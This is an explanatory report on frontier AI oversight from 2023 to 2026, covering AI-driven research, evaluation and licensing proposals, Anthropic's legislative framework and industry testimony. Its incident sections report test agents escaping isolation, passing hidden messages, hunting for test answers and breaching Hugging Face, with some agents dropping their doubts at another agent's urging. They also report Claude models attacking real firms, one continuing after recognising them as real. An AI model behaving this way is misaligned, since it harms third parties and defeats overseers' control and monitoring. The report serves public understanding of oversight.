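# How AI companies, lawmakers and security experts have negotiated the oversight of frontier AI

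## What is to be supervised, and by whom

Frontier AI oversight is the effort by governments and outside experts to supervise the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, called *frontier models*. Some laws define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to build it, some by the size of the company behind it, and some by what it can do in tests.

Until recently, AI companies mostly decided for themselves how to test their models and what to publish. Since mid-2026, the leading companies have asked governments to supervise them, largely because AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies also signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to a policy report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington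 think tank.

### From training to release

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. The network first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, as software adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. Later rounds reward it for helpful answers and finished tasks. The whole process uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations.

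*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides the work people do around that process into engineering and research. Engineering covers the code, the infrastructure and supervision of the training run. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

When training ends, the company has a working model that nobody outside can use yet. Its staff, sometimes with outside help, then carry out *pre-release evaluation*. They test, for example, whether the model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and how easily a user could get past its safeguards. The public then gets access through an app or other firms' software.

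Companies often begin *internal deployment*, the use of a model in their own work, months before public release. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a policy essay in Hyperdimensional, quotes OpenAI's statement that its team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, to improve the training of later versions. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about how much Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* recounts that the company did not unveil the model until April, and then declined to release it to the public because it was too good at finding software flaws.

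Oversight that begins at release comes too late to address harm a model causes before then. IFP reports that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic also warns of a slower danger, that the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand.

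California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to document their assessment of catastrophic risks, including risks from using a model inside the company. Hyperdimensional criticizes both laws for lacking any mechanism to check that a company follows its own plan.

### AI systems that build AI systems

*AI-driven development* is the use of AI systems to do the engineering and research that produce new AI systems. *Recursive self-improvement* is the end point of that trend, at which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people directing it. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer on the DeepLearning.AI site, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached recursive self-improvement,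 that it was not inevitable, and that it might come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

Anthropic backed the warning with figures about itself. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before the company launched its tool Claude Code in February 2025. This figure is probably low, since the remainder includes auto-generated code that no person typed either. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

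Anthropic's estimates of its gains from AI are smaller for research progress than for code output. The company calls its eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure counts lines and ignores their quality. The median researcher in the March poll estimated a fourfold gain in output, and the company thought the true gain was somewhat lower. In an August risk report on its models, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

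Part of the reason is arithmetic. If an engineer spends half the week coding and half on everything else, and coding becomes instantaneous, the same work still takes half a week, so output can at most double. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has met it in practice, with human review of code as the new bottleneck. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR who was writing for himself, observes that a strict bottleneck of this kind would also put a ceiling on the amount of code. An eightfold rise is hard to square with a ceiling of two. Either the other half of the job has sped up as well, or engineers now produce code that they would once have skipped. Anthropic reports some of the latter, such as exploratory tools and long-deferred repairs. (Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling.)

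Directing research takes judgment and is harder than writing code, and Anthropic's evidence that models can do it is thinner. Its staff collected 129 moments from real working sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed Claude models the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the human had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 chose better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

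The choice of cases favors the model, because every case began with a human mistake. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had already made a strong move, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The 64% therefore does not show that Claude is a better researcher than Anthropic's staff. The rise from 51% on the same test is more informative, though it also depends on one Claude model grading others.

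Another experiment shows how people and AI agents divided research work in the spring. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

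Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tracks the share of AI research that AI performs. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that Claude was by then "leading" 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction, still under human supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents, copies of the model that carry out tasks on their own, were doing research and engineering work.

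Supervising large numbers of agents is already a strain. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents were working six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar shift. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

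All of these numbers come from the companies. The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks without payment, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute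 does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance.

Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. IFP notes that Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, saw no recent speed-up in AI capabilities as of August. The gain still comes mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's account of the assessment, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

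Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American after the June essay that more AI-written code shows a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". The June data is consistent with that view. METR's estimate fits it less well, because it concerns how quickly the models improve, not how many lines of code they write. But there is a case for looking inside the companies even if AI only ever helps, because a new model will have been used for months to help build the next one before outsiders see it.

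### Evaluation, audit, verification and licensing

Proposals for supervision differ in what they let an outsider do. An *independent evaluation* is an outside body's own judgment of how risky a model is. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers read a private version of the company's August report. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that offered little evidence about risk.

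An *audit* is an outside check on whether a company does what its rules or the law require. Hyperdimensional gives the example of Walmart, whose reported income investors believe because an accounting firm has checked the books against common standards. The AI counterpart of those books is the *safety framework*, a company's published rules for testing its models and deciding when to hold them back. Within a day of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, an advocacy group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and people argued about it online because there was no trusted body to settle it. Even with an audit, a company could pass with a dangerous model if its framework requires little.

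*Verification* is a way for one party to confirm that another is keeping an agreement, without having to trust it. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites to confirm that the missiles were gone, and Anthropic cites the treaty as a precedent for a pause in AI development that rivals could check. (Hyperdimensional, like many writers, also uses "verification" for what auditors do.)

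*Licensing* makes an activity unlawful until an agency permits it. A drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States before the Food and Drug Administration approves it. An AI licence could cover the release of a model or, in a stricter version, its training or internal use. A licensing agency decides whether the company may proceed, whereas evaluators and auditors may find fault with a model and still leave that decision to the company.

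### The parties

The companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, own the models and hold most of the information about them. Legislators in the US Congress and in states such as California and New York can turn requests and promises into binding law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026, tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. Its British counterpart is the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

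The National Security Agency spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps civilian agencies and operators of infrastructure such as power grids and pipelines defend their own systems. Private evaluators work by agreement with the companies. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to models. Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

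### The example model

These parties want different things done at different times, which an invented case, the *example model*, can illustrate. A company with $2 billion a year in AI revenue finishes training the model on March 1, using 10^26 operations. From that day, the model writes most of the code for its successor. In April, during a test, it enters another firm's server without permission, but nobody is harmed. The company plans to release it on June 1.

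Which laws apply to the company depends on its revenue and the training compute. Whether the break-in is a *critical safety incident*, which a developer must report, depends on the definition, since some definitions require injury or major damage and others do not. The dates matter most for AI-driven development. An agency whose powers begin at release would first deal with the example model on June 1, after the model had spent 92 days writing code for the next one.

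## How AI companies have approached governments since 2023

### Testimony and promises, 2023–2024

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI systems. When Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three reforms, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself to outside computers. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred rules on particular uses of AI.

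In written answers after the hearing, Altman limited his request for licensing to future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe, so OpenAI's existing products would probably not have needed a licence. He also rejected the six-month pause in training that an open letter had called for that March, because he saw no reason yet to hold off on training the next model.

AI executives also spoke with officials privately. Vice President Kamala Harris had met Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the heads of Google and Microsoft at the White House on May 4. On July 21, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and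 to protect unreleased models from theft. Under those promises, the maker of the example model would have had to test it before June 1. The promises set no deadline for reporting the April break-in and no penalty for failing to report it.

Amodei testified to the same subcommittee four days after the announcement. He warned that within two to three years AI might let many more people carry out biological attacks, and recommended a testing and auditing regime for new models.

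Companies also dealt with governments at international summits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first formal testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that later became CAISI. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, but the companies still decided whether to release them.

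### The turn toward lighter rules

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on large developers, in the same month it signed the testing agreement. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI, which had required developers to report on their largest training runs. His administration invited written advice on a new plan.

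In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state AI laws. Google also asked for federal law to override state rules. Anthropic took a partly different position, urging the government to keep and strengthen its ability to test models for national security risks.

Altman testified to the Senate again on May 8, 2025, before the Commerce Committee. Its chair, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, asked how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be to America's chances in the AI race, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". OpenAI had by then stopped asking for licences, which are a form of prior approval. Altman's answer does not flatly contradict his 2023 position, however, because he had wanted licences only above a threshold and Cruz had described an unattractive version of prior approval.

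### Blueprints and briefings in 2026

The administration's interest grew after April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed how good its Mythos model was at finding security flaws. On June 2 Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government before release. Altman was in Washington the next day. Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026), a Bloomberg report, listed planned meetings at the White House and with Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was overseeing the House's work on AI regulation, and Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent. Altman and Sanders planned to talk mainly about distributing the wealth that AI creates.

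Alongside the private meetings, OpenAI published a blueprint for regulating frontier models the same day. The company's requests included a larger role for CAISI and more oversight of models that improve themselves. The order had not specified which agencies would review models or what a review would involve, and Claims Journal noted that this gave OpenAI room to influence those decisions. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, expected its collaboration with the government to grow as the models did.

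Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that Altman had not returned to his earlier support for licensing and was urging lawmakers to fund testing at the Commerce Department instead of requiring approval before AI models are released.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, spent months privately briefing the Trump administration, the leaders of rival companies and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. On July 14, he published an essay proposing a standards body funded by the industry, and said he hoped it would be running before the end of the year.

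Hassabis told Axios that what he had heard from the administration was "very positive" and that the other company leaders agreed at a high level. This is his own account of conversations for which there is no transcript, and leaders who agree "at a high level" may still disagree about a good deal. Amodei, for example, had called for an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block unsafe models. He and Hassabis differed on who should hold the authority, a central question in designing a regulator.

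By then the companies were also negotiating with the government over particular models. In June an export-control order had forced Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models, and the company bargained for two and a half weeks to bring them back, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" and used it to argue for a standing body. At least some of the companies' desire for formal rules therefore came from these ad hoc negotiations.

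### The Hugging Face breach

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. The models were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on them got around the isolation, found a way to leave one another messages and searched online for the answers to the test. They entered Hugging Face's systems expecting to find relevant data, though nobody had directed them to attack the company.

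Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials, inside OpenAI's systems.

In many cases the attack did not even help the agents cheat. They already had the correct answer days earlier but carried on because they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI says its grader did not check this. Some agents recognised what was happening and refused to take part. Others had doubts but dropped them when another agent told them to proceed.

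Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, says that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack and that its staff shut it down. They could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but did not know which model it was or whose. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement when it published the disclosure. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and its investigators connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

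When Hugging Face's staff investigated the attack, they first tried to analyse its records with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable Chinese model, on their own machines. Hugging Face did not treat the blocked requests as an argument against safeguards, but lawmakers would need to consider that safeguards can hinder defenders before requiring stricter ones.

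OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. A monitoring tool raised another alarm on June 27, and the staff on call let the test continue. When heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July, the security team repaired the affected system and testing resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board.

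OpenAI estimates that its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is based on the monitoring in place in late August, after the company had studied what went wrong, so it probably overstates what OpenAI could have done in July. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's report.

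An internal research model took most of the actions in the incident. OpenAI never intended to release it, so rules that apply only from release would not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, played a smaller part. The victim was the first outsider to learn that something was wrong.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In response to the news, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. In all three, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. The internet was in fact available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests,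 and Claude treated real companies as part of the exercise.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that the systems belonged to a real company and kept attacking them. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the open internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic was cautiously encouraged by this pattern but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

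Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, and contrasted them with OpenAI's. The contrast has some merit, because OpenAI's agents broke through their isolation, whereas Claude used a connection that people had left open. The excuse is weakest for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing the mistake.

These incidents came to light when they did only because of a deliberate search. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed them at the time, and neither had the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It says the wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. According to Axios, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

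The example model's break-in in April is the same kind of case. Its maker might not know about it by the planned release on June 1, and a duty to report incidents doesn't help with those a company hasn't found.

### From the breach to the September debates

The companies were already in contact with Washington before the breach, which made that contact more urgent. OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic's June essay and Hassabis's plan all came before July 21. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) reported on July 22 that Altman would brief the administration and lawmakers the following week. The stated subject was OpenAI's upcoming models, so he may well have arranged the trip before the disclosure.

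By the time Altman arrived in Washington, the breach was part of the agenda. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed a meeting that week between Senator Mark Warner, Altman and Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia. On July 29 Altman met lawmakers and told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (PYMNTS, 2026). This statement was broader than his June request for testing money, though "legislation" could cover many different measures.

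On July 28, employees published their own letter on the pace of AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the letter had support from senior leaders as well as staff.

The companies no longer controlled all of their contact with governments. In late August, the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena about the breach, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records it would leave out of a briefing or blueprint.

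The companies' leaders seemed briefly to agree in September, when Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow down frontier AI, and OpenAI and xAI backed it. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found no such agreement among lawmakers, or among the companies once there was a bill to discuss. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce Committee's bipartisan talks on AI legislation. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical, saying the talks risked letting the industry police itself.

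Two days later, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a draft that might require companies to get government approval before launching certain models, according to White in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. Altman had used the word "disastrous" in response to Cruz sixteen months earlier. If approval was in the draft all along, OpenAI was backing talks on a measure that Altman had urged Congress to reject in June, and the complaint about self-policing is hard to understand. More likely, the text was still changing, or approval would have depended on tests the industry ran itself.

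Several of the parties spoke at a summit that Politico held in Washington on September 16. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the idea that AI would make humanity extinct a "hoax". Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said it was naive to expect China to follow if America limited itself, and that Congress could not work out the right rules without members of the industry. His committee was then reviewing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would set safety obligations for developers.

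Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, took the companies' warnings at face value. He argued that if the developers were "ringing the alarm bells", Congress should pause the most dangerous research and set up a federal agency, a conclusion most of the companies had not drawn. He and Sanders had introduced a bill to do both.

Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, told the same audience that businesses benefit from knowing "the rules of the road". Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was more specific. White reports that he objected to the idea that nobody is responsible when an agent does the damage, and wanted whoever is behind a cyberattack to answer for it. He was the only speaker whose company had been the target of such an attack.

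On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord, another set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic also drafted a bill, a variation on the FRONTIER Act, which was leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who often criticises AI companies on safety grounds, considered the bill stronger than that act in some ways and weaker in others. He was not convinced that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) includes AI safety "backstopped by law" in one of the five goals by which the company judges its progress, so its interest in legislation is unsurprising. A draft bill is also easier to criticise than a call for regulation, because readers can see which state protections it would remove.

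### Anthropic's promised conversations

In its June essay on AI systems that build their successors, Anthropic promised to organise conversations in the coming months among policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and to publish the results. The conversations would include people missing from most meetings between AI companies and governments, and would focus on full recursive self-improvement and better ways for developers to coordinate. The essay left some questions open, including what should trigger a pause, what should end one and who should decide.

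Six months later, Anthropic does not appear to have published the results. The conversations may have taken place privately, and Anthropic may still publish a report. The closest public equivalent is a series of discussions about moral formation, roughly how an AI system should acquire good character. Anthropic describes these as the first of many and plans to include legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions in discussions of broader questions, such as how AI is changing work. These subjects are worthwhile but only loosely related to the conditions for a pause.

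Anthropic has meanwhile continued to take its own positions, including in Amodei's September essay and the leaked bill. Without a published record of the conversations, the public cannot tell whether people outside the industry influenced the essay or the bill.

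## A federal agency that could stop a release

Anthropic wants the US government to have the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. On June 10, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier AI now needs the kind of regulation that governs aircraft. The company's *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a proposal for legislation published the same day, sets out duties for developers and several ways a government could enforce them. The essay makes the power sound stronger than the framework does, and some press coverage made it sound stronger still.

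### Why Amodei wants more than disclosure

Amodei does not think binding rules would have worked in 2023 or 2024. The dangers were foreseeable then, but nobody knew what form they would take or how best to test for them, and a detailed law could easily have created paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic had this problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it wrote for itself. When it set requirements for future models in advance, the least important ones could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list at all. A company can revise its own policy much more easily than Congress can revise a statute. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety practices, hoping the disclosures would help later lawmakers decide what to regulate.

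Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to act on. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. He thinks biological risks may follow soon, and that serious risks from models acting on their own may come not long after.

A law that requires only disclosure cannot stop a release. A company could truthfully report that its model helps people make biological weapons, release it the same day and still comply with the law. The people most exposed to the danger would have no say in the decision. A company that holds its model back may also lose customers to a rival that does not, and only governments can set legally binding rules for the whole industry, as Anthropic's *Policy* page points out.

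Amodei also argues that lawmakers who wait for a disaster will act too late, because Congress can take several years to pass a law and models change a great deal in that time. He wants a limited power now and accepts that governments may need harsher measures later if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very capable AI, so he would limit the power to block releases to four specific risks and protect it against political favouritism. Much of the framework's complexity comes from trying to do both at once.

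### The comparison with aircraft

Amodei models the new regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). To get a type certificate for a new airliner design, a manufacturer must show the FAA, through analysis, ground tests and flight tests, that the design meets published safety standards. The factory needs a separate approval, and each aircraft needs its own certificate before it can carry passengers. The FAA can also ground aircraft that are already flying, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people.

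Amodei wants frontier models to go through technical testing and auditing, and he wants the government to stop or undo the release of any that fall short. He compares them to aircraft, cars and drugs because modern economies depend on these products and because they can kill large numbers of people when badly designed or operated. The comparison is moderate, since certification regulates air travel without trying to end it.

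The comparison works less well for the tests. Aviation standards draw on decades of accident investigations and on well-understood physics, so an engineer can calculate the load a wing must bear. There is no equivalent figure for how much help a model may give someone trying to make a pathogen, and Anthropic acknowledges that frontier AI evaluation is a young field. A prototype airliner also flies with a test crew until the FAA approves it, whereas the example model is used for real work inside the company for 92 days before its release.

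The 737 MAX also shows that it matters who does the checking. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Amodei leaves open whether the government should evaluate models with its own staff or authorise and inspect private organisations that do it.

Under Anthropic's framework, a company may release its model unless the government finds a reason to intervene, whereas an airliner cannot fly until the regulator certifies it. This is the biggest difference between the two systems, and it makes Anthropic's plan weaker than the licensing Altman proposed in 2023.

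### Which companies and which risks

The rules would apply only to companies that develop models using more than 10^25 training operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial threshold would exempt universities and small firms. It would also exempt a start-up that trained a model as large as the example model but earned $300 million and spent $800 million on research, however dangerous the model was.

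The duties concern four dangers: help with making biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape their developers' control, and the automation of research. Anthropic chose these because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and frontier models could plausibly enable it soon. It included automated research because that could accelerate or amplify the other three. A company would therefore have to test and report on how well its models can do AI research, even if they had no unusual skill in biology or hacking.

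### What a company would have to publish

Each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it evaluates the four risks and how it decides whether to develop and release a model. It would also name the executive responsible for carrying out the framework. The company would have to follow its framework and certify once a year that it had done so. It would face civil penalties for material misrepresentation.

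The company would also have to publish a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities, limitations and test results. This requirement would apply when the company publicly released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones in any of the four areas, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model.

At least every six months, the company would publish a *risk report* covering every model in public use and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. The report would describe what the models can do, the ways they might cause a catastrophe, the precautions against each, and the risk that remains.

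Under Anthropic's standard for these reports, readers of the public version should judge the level of risk much as they would if they had seen everything the company knows. Companies could still redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if they noted what kind of material they had removed. Anthropic itself may find this standard hard to meet, given how much it redacted from METR's assessment this autumn.

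A company would report critical safety incidents to the agency within 15 days of discovering them. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, sets the same deadline. Reports to the agency would be exempt from public records laws, so outsiders might never see them.

The framework would also require companies to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, from outside thieves and disloyal staff, and to test those defences regularly. Employees could take concerns to the agency without fear of retaliation.

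### The outside evaluator

Each company would have to start working with at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, use the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review of the latest risk report, covering the quality of the evidence and reasoning, the redactions, and any disagreement about the level of risk. The evaluator could not disclose confidential information, but the company generally could not otherwise restrict what the evaluator published, including complaints about the company's conduct during the review.

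A company that chooses its own evaluator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be assigned to companies at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Evaluators would certify their independence, which could mean disclosing their funding, shareholdings and board seats. They might also have to wait before taking a job with a developer. Government money or a common industry fund could pay for the work, so that no evaluator depended on a single client.

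Assigning evaluators at random would do the most to prevent abuse, because a company that doesn't choose its evaluator can't reward a lenient one by hiring it again. Anthropic firmly recommends requiring companies to engage an evaluator, but says only that agencies *could* assign evaluators at random. A legislature could adopt the requirement without random assignment.

### When the agency could act

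The framework is least definite about the power to block a release. Anthropic recommends most of the framework's provisions but presents this one as a set of "possible approaches", and says policymakers could start with a less strict approach and reconsider it as models improve.

In the approach that Anthropic describes, an agency reads the company's documents and the evaluator's findings and looks for any of these violations:

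- The company has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with their safeguards active.

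The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on deploying further models until the company corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on the use of models already released.

Only the last item on the list concerns danger, and one of Anthropic's suggested safeguards would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The FAA has no such restriction. If government scientists concluded that a model would help someone make a pathogen, but the company and its evaluator both rated the risk as low, the agency could argue that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access. It would have no grounds to act if the evaluator was competent and simply disagreed. This would no longer be a problem if a government body took over the evaluator's role, an arrangement Anthropic describes as ideal.

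Under another safeguard, the agency would have to sue to impose any of these measures, and a judge would decide. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic suggests either a fast-track lawsuit or a provisional order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards. Lawmakers could combine these pieces as they liked, so the framework could produce either a fairly strong regulator or a fairly weak one.

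Press accounts described a simpler plan than Amodei's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that he wanted an agency able to block a release "from Day 1", and Quartz wrote of authority to "block or delay" deployments. Axios was contrasting Amodei with Hassabis, whose standards body would start with voluntary reviews, and Amodei does want his plan to have legal force from the beginning. But the duty to engage an evaluator could take six months to begin, the agency might have to go to court, and lawmakers could start with a milder system.

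Amodei's wording contributed to the confusion. He first writes that releases should be "blocked or reversed" when models do not meet high standards of safety. A few lines later, he asks for a power to "block or deter" deployment, a phrase the framework also uses. Because large fines can deter a release, a law that imposed them but gave no power to stop a release would arguably meet the second description, though it would fall well short of the FAA's powers.

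### The example model

The company that made the example model would clearly fall under these rules, because its training compute is ten times the threshold and its revenue is four times the threshold. In this example, the law has been in force for a year and the company published its last risk report on February 1.

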